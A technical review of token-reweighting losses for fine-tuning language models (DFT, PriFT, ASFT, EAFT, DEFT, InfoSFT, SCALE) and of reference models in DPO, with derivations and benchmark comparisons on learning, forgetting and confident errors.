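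The difference in range is easier to separate from accuracy with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where DFT and PriFT-prob both scored 31.4 on single attempts but PriFT-prob scored 63.7 on Pass@16, against 54.2 for DFT. A frozen prior helps less when the prior is weak. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was weaker at mathematics, DFT led by 18.5 to 15.9 on single attempts and was only 2 points behind on Pass@16.

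Keeping that range also helped in later reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce solutions the model still produces. After DFT, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.3 points from reinforcement learning and ended at 39.6 per cent on single attempts. After the log loss, it gained 19.5 points and ended at 42.7 per cent, and after PriFT-prob it ended at 46.2 per cent.

The choice of data had as large an effect as the choice of weight. Training with the unweighted log loss on solutions from a model in the same family brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 40.1 per cent on single attempts, about the same as PriFT-prob on the original solutions. Solutions from a similar model presumably contain fewer improbable targets, so weighting makes less difference.

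### Where each kind of weight leads

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out what each kind of weight would produce if training continued to its limit. Suppose a context recurs in the data. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of its labels that give token k, and let $r_k$ be the frozen model's probability for that token. The average loss with frozen weights is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k\, r_k \log p_k.$$

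This is the log loss for a dataset that contains the labels in proportions $\pi_k r_k$ instead of $\pi_k$. Its minimum matches those proportions:

$$p_k = \frac{\pi_k\, r_k}{\sum_j \pi_j\, r_j}.$$

Frozen weights thus aim at the data multiplied by the prior.

For online weights, which come from the model in training, suppose that each round of training holds the weights fixed, reaches the minimum and then recomputes them. Each round multiplies the model's current probabilities by the label shares and rescales. After n rounds,

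$$p_k \propto r_k\, \pi_k^{\,n}.$$

The prior enters this formula once and the data n times, so the probability of the most common label approaches 1 as n grows, provided the starting model gave that label a nonzero probability.

Take two answers with label shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and a starting model that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows the probability of the first answer:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
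|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Online weights | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

With frozen weights, the model settles at a probability of about 0.14 for the first answer and 0.86 for the second. It would come to prefer the first answer only if more than 90 per cent of the labels gave that answer. With online weights, it prefers the first answer after six rounds, and a stronger initial preference for the second would have delayed the change but not prevented it. If the first answer is right, freezing the weights therefore preserves a confident error that the data would otherwise have corrected, but it keeps the model correct if the first answer is a mistake shared by most annotators.

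Real DFT recomputes its weights at every step instead of after a full round. In this example it moves in the same direction, but slowly. At the start, the gap between the two logits closes at a rate of 0.036, compared with 1 for the log loss.

Online weights overcome the model's initial preferences in the derivation, which seems to contradict PriFT's experiments, where the weights exaggerated those preferences. The results differ because the derivation gives one context many labels, while most contexts in a fine-tuning dataset have only one. With a single label, multiplying by the prior changes nothing after rescaling, so the log loss, DFT and PriFT-prob all have the same optimum if the model has enough capacity to fit every label.

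The weights then affect only the path towards that optimum. They determine which targets gain probability first and which lose it when several compete for the same parameters. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li et al.) argues more generally that a token's weight changes the course of training instead of scaling a fixed result. Fine-tuning usually stops after one to three passes through the data, so the path matters more than the optimum. In so short a run, DFT can strengthen the model's existing preferences faster than it teaches the model the labels that contradict them. The majority effect is more likely where the model treats many contexts alike, as with the opening words of a solution.

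### Adding a penalty for drift

Another way to limit drift is to keep DFT's online weights and penalise the model for moving away from its starting predictions. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT), add such a penalty to the DFT loss:

$$\lambda \sum_k r_k \log \frac{r_k}{p_k}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the current predictions match the starting ones. The penalty moves each token's logit by $\lambda(r_k - p_k)$. For the target that fell from 0.1 to 0.001, with λ = 0.05, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the penalty adds 0.005 to DFT's push of 0.001. The combined push is much weaker than PriFT-prob's 0.1, but the penalty acts on every token in the vocabulary, including ones that never appear as targets. It also leaves room for learning, since a target that starts at 0.01 can rise to about 0.95 before the penalty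 cancels DFT's push.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 mathematical solutions. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Log loss | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| Log loss with KL penalty | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 |

In medicine, the weight and the penalty each lowered accuracy when used alone with the log loss, but together they raised it by almost 9 points. A second comparison in the same paper puts DFT lower still, at 26.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty stopping DFT's drift, and their measurements of divergence during training support that. But DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers, reached 42.3, so a good part of the improvement may have come from medical knowledge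 the model already had but did not use on these questions, rather than from new learning.

ASFT's advantage over DFT is less consistent elsewhere. With 30,000 mathematical examples instead of 100,000, DFT was slightly ahead, at 27.7 to 27.2. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on general chat data and averaged twelve scores, mostly for reasoning. The average was 42.2 before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was 36.0 with the log loss, 35.3 with DFT and 37.6 with ASFT. On one set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 16.4 per cent to 0.4 with DFT but rose to 18.4 with ASFT. ASFT's penalty did not protect every ability, though. On a mathematics test, the model lost 15 points of single-attempt accuracy with ASFT and almost none with DFT.

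ASFT also takes more computing resources than frozen weights. PriFT needs one stored number per token, whereas ASFT's penalty needs the starting model's whole prediction at every position. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, keeping a frozen copy of the starting model raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and lengthened training by 24 per cent. Memory use fell to 41 gigabytes when they trained only a small set of added weights, which the software can switch off to recover the starting model. This version had a medical score of 39.5.

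*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer used ASFT on a much larger scale, applying it with λ = 0.1 to a model with 744 billion parameters. The benchmarks compare the result with an older Writer model and with competitors' models, so they do not show how much ASFT contributed.

Writer's version calculates the penalty from the target token alone, as p₀/p − 1 − log(p₀/p). This saves computation but changes what the model can learn. The target's logit now moves by

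$$(1-p)\left[\,p - 0.1\left(1 - \frac{p_0}{p}\right)\right].$$

A target that starts at p = 0.01 stops rising at p = 0.011. Any target that starts below 0.025 gets stuck below 0.05 unless updates for other tokens raise it. With the full penalty at the same strength, the target could rise to about 0.9. The shortcut may have done little harm for Writer, because its training data were successful attempts that a model wrote after seeing an outline of a solution, and these should contain few very improbable targets. On data full of new facts, the same penalty would block most of the learning.

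### Showing the frozen model the answer

All of these methods use the starting model's opinion of a token without any evidence about whether the token is right. Hu and colleagues add some evidence by showing the frozen model the known final answer, c, before it scores each step of the solution. The model in training never sees the answer in its prompt. Their method, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), uses the resulting probability as the weight. By Bayes' rule,

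$$\text{weight} = p_0(\text{token}) \times \frac{p_0(c \mid \text{solution up to and including the token})}{p_0(c \mid \text{solution before the token})}.$$

Suppose a step has a starting probability of 0.05, and taking it raises the frozen model's chance of reaching the known answer from 0.2 to 0.6. That chance has tripled, so the step's weight also triples, from 0.05 to 0.15. A variation in wording that leaves the chance unchanged keeps its starting probability as its weight.

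The ratio has its largest effect on the final answer. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.02 and the frozen copy has Canberra in its prompt as the answer, the weight rises from 0.02 to nearly 1, and the correction gets almost the full gradient of the log loss. A false label of Sydney would get the same increase. SPFT therefore relies on the label for the final answer and on the starting model for the steps in between. The formula is only approximate in practice, because showing a language model an answer in its prompt is not the same as conditioning on a solution that ends with that answer.

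Hu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 10,000 training solutions and eight attempts per test problem:

| Method | Average of single attempts | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.7 | 61.1 |
| Log loss | 33.9 | 57.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 49.8 |
| ASFT | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| PriFT-prob | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| SPFT | 42.7 | 64.7 |

DFT, ASFT and PriFT-prob rank in the same order on the best of 8 as in Wang and colleagues' results. However, the untrained model's single-attempt score is 33.7 in Hu and colleagues' test and 21.0 in Wang and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least probable tokens, while Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. DFT's lead over the untrained model is 15 points in Wang and colleagues' test and 2 in Hu and colleagues', where PriFT-prob leads by 5 and SPFT by 9. DFT's smaller lead is what one would expect if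 much of its gain at temperature 1 came from sharper predictions, though the prompts and training sets also differ.

SPFT did not outperform PriFT-prob on every model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-prob scored 48.6 on single attempts, while SPFT scored 47.8. A variant of SPFT that trains only on tokens whose weight is above the average for their response reached 49.7.

Freezing the reference model still improved single-attempt accuracy when the reference was given the answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was 32.9 per cent using weights from the frozen model and 29.8 per cent using weights from the current one. The best-of-8 scores were almost equal, at 55.7 and 54.9, and on one benchmark using the current model's weights scored 11 points higher. In this test, therefore, freezing did little to preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

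For programming tasks, the known answer is itself a program, and showing it to the frozen model makes the model assign high probability to even routine code. Hu and colleagues got better results by showing the model a short description of the algorithm and data structures instead. Average accuracy was 59.7 per cent with the description, 57.7 per cent with the complete program and 58.0 per cent with PriFT-prob.

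*What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) uses the frozen model to measure how much each target token depends on the question. It computes the token's log loss with and without the question in the prompt, and the score is the fraction of the loss that the question removes. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.70, because its log loss falls from 2.3 to 0.69. A token that is equally probable either way scores zero. The training weight combines this score with the current model's probability. The score can separate tokens that matter to the task from words that merely continue the sentence smoothly, but it doesn't measure whether the tokens are correct. A question about Australia's capital makes both Canberra and Sydney more probable, so a wrong label of Sydney could also score highly.

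## Telling ignorance from confident disagreement

When a model gives a target token a probability of 0.01, the remaining 0.99 may go to a single other token or be spread over many. A weight that depends only on the target's probability is the same in both cases. The entropy of the model's prediction is lower in the first case, and computing it requires no frozen copy of the model. Diao and colleagues use entropy in Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) to separate missing knowledge from confident conflicts, in which the model is sure of one token and the training data gives another.

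EAFT multiplies each token's log loss by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens divided by log 20 (about 3.0), the highest entropy that 20 tokens can have. Using only 20 tokens takes almost no memory and loses little, since their entropy has a correlation of 0.999 with that of the whole vocabulary.

Two predictions can both give the target a probability of 0.01 but differ in normalised entropy. At an entropy of 0.05, one rival token has about 0.97 of the probability. At 0.8, the prediction is about as spread out as one with eleven equally likely tokens.

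| Loss | Push when the model is sure of a rival (0.05) | Push when it is undecided (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAFT | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The argument for treating the two predictions differently is that the log loss lowers the logit of a single favourite token by 0.97 in the first, but spreads the decrease over many tokens in the second. If the favourite reflects knowledge that the model also uses elsewhere, the first update probably does more damage.

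In a conflict between just two tokens, EAFT learns the target nearly as slowly as DFT. When the target's probability p is small, EAFT's gate is about p(1 + log(1/p))/3, which shrinks almost as fast as p itself. By Lin and Ie's single-example calculation, a target that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches 0.5 after 3.9 units of time with the log loss, 66 with EAFT and 98 with DFT. From a start of 0.0001, the times are 8.5, about 3,300 and 9,998. EAFT's advantage over DFT is therefore mostly on targets about which the model is undecided.

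### Where confident conflicts come from

Diao and colleagues plotted training tokens by probability and entropy. In text the model had written itself, tokens were either probable or in high-entropy positions. Text from another source also had a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy. Sampling explains the difference, because a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 will write a different one only 3% of the time, while another writer's choices don't depend on the model's probabilities.

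The conflicting tokens included personal names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. High-entropy tokens were more often words like "depends" and "vary", where a line of reasoning can branch. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the solutions for the mathematical experiments, and Diao and colleagues kept 19,000 with correct answers. Most of the conflicts in those solutions were probably differences in wording or method, not mistakes in the data.

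In a pilot experiment, dropping the loss on tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both entropy and probability almost eliminated the forgetting. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't establish that low entropy is what makes an improbable token harmful. Dropping the loss on an equal number of equally improbable tokens at high-entropy positions would test that.

### How much EAFT learns and retains

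The main experiments compared EAFT with other losses on three instruction-tuned models. The mathematics score is the average of results on two years of AIME, a competition for American school students, and a set of easier word problems. The general score is the average of results on tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Model | Score | Untrained | Log loss | DFT | EAFT |
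|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, the general average fell by 4.6 points with the log loss and 1.0 with EAFT, while the two methods' mathematics scores were almost equal. But that model had little left to learn from the data, since even training with the log loss raised its mathematics score by only 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-32B is a better test because its mathematics score rose by 22.7 points with the log loss and 21.7 with EAFT. EAFT also avoided about two thirds of the forgetting.

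Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the mathematics average by about a point, and the small gaps between EAFT and the log loss mean little. The results on retaining general ability are more consistent. After medical training, another version of Qwen3-4B lost 4.8 points of general ability with the log loss and 1.6 with EAFT, while the medical scores were equal. After training on software tool use, general ability fell by 6.3 points with the log loss and 3.6 with EAFT, but EAFT also improved tool use by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the log loss.

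All the methods used the same learning rate and up to ten passes through the data. EAFT shrinks the average gradient, so a comparison with the log loss at lower learning rates would be useful here too. Diao and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks they report, which could inflate the results for any of the methods.

Masking low-entropy tokens outright worked much less well. Removing the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score to 65.6, below its starting score. The model already predicted most of these tokens, so they would have produced only tiny gradients anyway. The lost learning must have come largely from the tokens where the model confidently predicted something else, so at least some of those carried information it needed.

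### Why DFT's results reverse on base models

DFT trailed the log loss in mathematics on all three of these models, by 4 to 11 points. On base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, the order is the opposite. Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, trained three of them on NuminaMath and averaged 16 sampled answers per problem:

| Base model | Log loss | DFT | EAFT |
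|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 | 32.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 37.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.0 | 34.7 | 19.8 |

The gains for DFT match those in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, but EAFT does no better than the log loss. Wang and colleagues, who proposed DEFT, found the same on four base models and suggest that confident conflicts are too rare in such data for EAFT to matter.

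Another explanation is how each gate affects the final probabilities. EAFT's gate depends on the prediction but not on which token is the target, so all the labels for a repeated context get the same weight. This weight cancels, so the learned probabilities match the label frequencies, as they do with the log loss. The exception is a model that is already completely certain, for which the gate is zero and nothing changes. DFT instead concentrates probability on the leading answer, which helps when a test samples answers from the model.

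Measurements of entropy after training support this. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems and found that entropy rose slightly after training with the log loss or EAFT but collapsed after training with DFT.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested how much sharper predictions matter in *InfoSFT* by always taking the most probable token, which removes their benefit. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 61.6 with the log loss and 59.2 with DFT, although DFT was ahead when they sampled at temperature 0.7. Llama 3.1 8B also did better with the log loss, at 24.0 to 15.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did much better with DFT, at 65.4 to 53.4, so sharper predictions cannot fully explain DFT's advantage.

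The training text matters as well. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long reasoning between special markers before it answers. The untrained model scored 43.7 per cent on problems from the AMC, another school competition. Two passes with the log loss raised this to 52.4, but DFT lowered it to 38.1. The model assigned the opening marker a very low probability, so DFT gave it almost no weight and the model never learned the format.

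Diao and colleagues' models resemble this case more than the base models do. Instruction tuning had probably already sharpened their predictions, and the solutions they trained on came from a stronger model whose style they had not yet learned. No experiment separates the effects of these two causes from the effect of longer training, but together they make DFT's poor results less surprising.

### Errors that an entropy gate protects

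If a model confidently predicts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correct label, Canberra, creates a confident conflict. EAFT reduces that label's weight to about 0.05, the same weight it would give the false label Sydney if the model confidently predicted Canberra. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method hinders the correction of outdated facts and preserves confident hallucinations. They recommend it for adding abilities, not for overriding the model's existing beliefs.

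They also consider it an advantage that the gate reacts during training, because if the model becomes overconfident about a hallucination, EAFT lowers the loss on that token. But that loss is what would correct the hallucination, so lowering it helps only if the label is wrong.

This problem especially affects facts. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that low-entropy tokens are often nouns and numbers, and that forcing the model to be less certain of them makes it forget facts. That is a reason to protect these tokens when the model's facts are right, but they are the tokens that need to change when its facts are outdated.

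*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) takes the opposite approach for subjects with many new facts. Its gated loss gives nearly the full log loss to tokens that the frozen starting model considered improbable. Tokens that the starting model already predicts get DFT's weighting and a penalty for drift. This protects familiar material without blocking corrections, but a wrong label also gets nearly full weight if the starting model assigns it a low probability.

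High entropy is ambiguous too. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that it can reflect either a lack of knowledge or a choice between several good continuations. If most high-entropy positions are choices of wording, much of EAFT's gradient goes toward teaching one writer's style. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) drops the log loss on high-entropy tokens and on tokens where the model has drifted from its starting predictions. It reports better mathematics scores than log-loss training on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It also adds penalties that preserve entropy and limit drift on the dropped tokens, so the gain may not come from the choice of which tokens to drop.

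### DEFT and its moving gate

DEFT combines the two signals in its gate $p^\alpha$, where α is the sum of the squared probabilities in the prediction. α is near 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and near 0 when the probability is spread over many tokens. For a target with p = 0.01, the push is about 0.013 in the first case and about 0.65 in the second. DEFT thus acts like DFT when the model confidently predicts a different token, and more like the log loss elsewhere. Unlike EAFT, it keeps nearly the full push on a token that the model predicts with moderate or high confidence, because $p^\alpha$ is then close to 1 or at least not small.

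Wang and colleagues arrived at this rule by first making α a function of p alone:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

They chose the formula, a Cayley transform, because it rises smoothly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. They picked these endpoints to get the behavior they wanted from the loss, and many other curves have the same endpoints. Replacing the formula with the sum of squared probabilities makes α depend on the probabilities of the rivals as well as the target.

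On mathematics, DEFT kept most of the advantage of the loss 1 − p. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Base model | Log loss | Loss 1 − p | EAFT | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 10.8 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 32.1 | 15.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5 | 35.8 | 23.4 | 36.6 |

In medicine the differences were smaller and less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.0 with DEFT and 50.2 with the log loss, but Llama 3.2 3B did best with the log loss, averaging 41.0 compared with 39.9 for DEFT.

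The most striking result is on the figfont puzzles, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.0 per cent after DEFT, 47.7 after EAFT and only 0.8 after the log loss. This result is unreliable, because in *Beyond Log Likelihood* the same model solved 35.2 per cent of such puzzles after the log loss. Either the set-ups differed in some important way or success varies greatly between runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested for forgetting by training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and then giving it medical questions. The model averaged 45.4 after training with DEFT and 43.1 with the log loss. They report an average of 41.9 for EAFT, but the ten scores in that row average 44.7. Before the mathematical training, the model averaged 22.8 on the same benchmarks, so the training roughly doubled its medical scores with every loss. The test therefore measures how well the training transfers, perhaps including the habit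 of answering in the expected format, and provides little evidence about forgetting.

### InfoSFT and middle-confidence tokens

InfoSFT goes back to a weight that depends only on p, but one that favours targets of middling probability:

$$w(p) = p\left[\log\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right],$$

or zero when p is above 0.93. The weight is 0.07 at p = 0.01, peaks at about 1.3 near p = 0.57 and falls to 0.35 at p = 0.9. Multiplying by 1 − p gives a push that peaks near p = 0.35. At p = 0.01, the push is about 10 per cent of that peak, compared with 4 per cent for DFT. InfoSFT is therefore somewhat kinder to improbable targets, but it cannot tell a confident conflict from an undecided prediction.

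Sabbaghi and colleagues derive the weight by treating each training answer as one sample from an expert who might have answered differently. They look for the update that brings the model closest to the expert while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. The best update gives the answer the same probability as the expert does, so the answer's logit should rise by the difference between the expert's log-odds and the model's. They don't know the expert's probability, so they use 0.93 throughout, based on how confident models are in their own correct responses.

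The preference for tokens of middling probability comes from how Sabbaghi and colleagues turn that result into a gradient weight, not from the result itself. If the expert's probability is 0.93, the ideal rise in the logit is 7.2 for an answer the model puts at 0.01 and 2.6 for one at 0.5, so the improbable answer should move further. The gradient weight reverses this order because their policy-gradient formula multiplies the ideal rise by p, the model's probability for the answer. One gradient step with that weight is not the update they proved best, so the argument for InfoSFT has to rest on its experiments.

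InfoSFT's results are encouraging. On MATH500 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it beat the better of the other two losses by about 4 points on each model. It scored 66.2 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 69.7 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 27.8 with Llama 3.1 8B. On code it was about level with DFT, except for a 3-point lead with Llama on one benchmark.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested forgetting over a range of learning rates and with one or two passes through the data, so that a loss would not look better just because it trained the model more slowly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use. In both cases InfoSFT gave the best balance between new and old abilities, and in chemistry it also reached the highest accuracy. With the log loss, the model learned tool use better but lost more of its old abilities.

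On the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, InfoSFT scored 47.5 on the AMC problems, better than the untrained model but worse than the log loss. A model trained for one pass with the log loss and then one with InfoSFT solved 50.0 per cent of AIME problems within eight attempts, compared with 43.3 per cent after two passes with the log loss. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems. Still, the order makes sense, because the log loss first makes the new format probable enough for InfoSFT to learn from.

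### Reversing an update after training

All these gates act while the model is learning. Li and colleagues propose SCALE, which adjusts the result of ordinary training afterward. They first train a small set of added weights with the log loss and freeze them. A second stage then learns a multiplier λ for the added weights' contribution at each token and in each part of the network. A λ between 0 and 1 weakens the contribution, a negative λ reverses it, and a λ above 1 extrapolates it beyond what the model learned.

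The second stage ignores the labels and adjusts λ to minimise entropy. Suppose part of an update favours the right answer. If the model already gives that answer a probability of 0.7, strengthening that part lowers entropy, so SCALE strengthens it. If the model gives the answer only 0.2, strengthening that part raises entropy, so SCALE weakens it or reverses it, a reversal that Li and colleagues derive. The second stage may therefore undo the partial correction of a model that is still wrong after the first.

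SCALE averaged 37.8 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 43.6 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 36.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base, beating DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points. It also had the best average on code for all three models, though its lead over TALR on the smallest was 0.01 points. However, Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for λ and report the one that scored best on the benchmarks, so the comparison favours SCALE. Minimising entropy also sharpens predictions by design, which helps on tests that average sampled answers. Results on general ability were mixed. Compared with the first stage, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one set of reasoning tasks rose from 49.1 to 64.5, while its OpenBookQA score fell from 35.4 to 30.8.

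### Learning from the model's own answers

Diao and colleagues designed EAFT to imitate on-policy training, in which the current model generates the answers it learns from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and, at each level of new skill, compared the versions that best retained old abilities. Reinforcement learning left those abilities nearly intact even without a penalty for drifting from the original model, while fine-tuned models lost more of them as they learned more of the new task.

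Further experiments tested which feature of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot as little as one that also learned from its failures. An offline method that used another model's failures led to about as much forgetting as fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on which model produced the answers, not on whether training included negative examples.

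Their explanation is that on-policy learning changes the model no more than necessary. Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Training only on its correct samples raises the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their ratio. Of all the distributions that give wrong answers zero probability, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, 0.92. Training on a dataset that contains only the second answer would produce a divergence of 2.3 without making the model any more accurate.

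In a small image-classification experiment, divergence from the starting model on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it accounted for 71 per cent. For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting model's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the log loss need not cause much forgetting if its targets are close to what the starting model already predicts.

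Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found similar differences on larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, or trained it with GRPO on its own. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on others, in points:

| New task | Log loss: gain | Log loss: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
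|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

One of their results fits poorly with the idea that confident conflicts in the original data cause most forgetting. They fine-tuned each model on correct answers it had written itself before training, which should contain very few such conflicts at the start. Yet after training on general knowledge this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

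The likely reason is that the answers stay fixed while the model changes. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least as well as with the larger model's answers. As training proceeds, old answers may come to conflict with the model's confident predictions. EAFT could catch some of these conflicts because it recomputes entropy at every step, whereas a mask computed once from the starting model would miss them.

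Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on its own initial answers, instruction training led to a divergence of 25 and a loss of 3 points, while general-knowledge training led to a divergence of 3 and a loss of 14 points. Divergence is therefore a poor guide to how forgetting differs between tasks, though it may be useful for comparing methods on one task.

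On-policy training can also leave confident errors uncorrected. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.0001, nearly every group of 16 samples contains only wrong answers with equal rewards, so GRPO changes nothing. But if Canberra appears in a group, the checker rewards it and marks the confident answers wrong, whereas EAFT reduces the training signal toward Canberra because the model is confident in another answer.

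## Reference models in preference training

In reinforcement learning, a model that is confident that Australia's capital is Sydney learns about Canberra only if it happens to write Canberra. A preference pair contains a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected, so the model can learn from a better answer that it would almost never have written. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception shared by half of all people, which a model should know about but should not state as fact in half of its answers. The paper's method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model throughout training with a reference model, usually the starting one. The form of the loss determines how much the reference model counts when it gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred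 one.

### From preference pairs to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average reward r(y) of the model's responses y minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The distribution that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

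$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The training data contains the annotator's choices but not these rewards. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two by assuming that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. The method would otherwise be impractical, because calculating Z means summing over every response the model could write.

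What remains depends on two margins. The reference margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$, is how much more log-probability the reference gives the preferred response than the rejected one. It is negative when the reference disagrees with the annotator. Researchers call such a pair misranked, although the annotator may be the one who is wrong. The policy margin, $m$, is the same quantity for the model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The DPO loss for one pair is

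$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

and its derivative with respect to the policy margin is −β times the weight

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta(m_{\text{ref}} - m)\big).$$

DPO is therefore the log loss applied to a choice between two responses. The model implies a probability s = σ(β(m − m_ref)) that the annotator picks the preferred response, and the weight 1 − s replaces the push 1 − p. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to this weight. Within a response, improbable tokens still receive the largest pushes, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate, because the updates no longer shrank as it separated the two responses.

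### When the pushing stops

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that if the reference is a copy of the starting model, the two margins are equal at the first step, so every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. Unlike the gates that depend on p, DPO's initial weight is therefore the same whether the starting model makes the preferred response a thousand times more probable than the rejected one or a thousand times less.

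Later in training, the reference model determines when each pair's weight fades. The weight falls to 0.12 once β(m − m_ref) reaches 2, which for β = 0.1 means that the margin has risen by 20. The required rise is the same for every pair, so a pair whose margin started far below zero can still have a negative margin when its weight fades.

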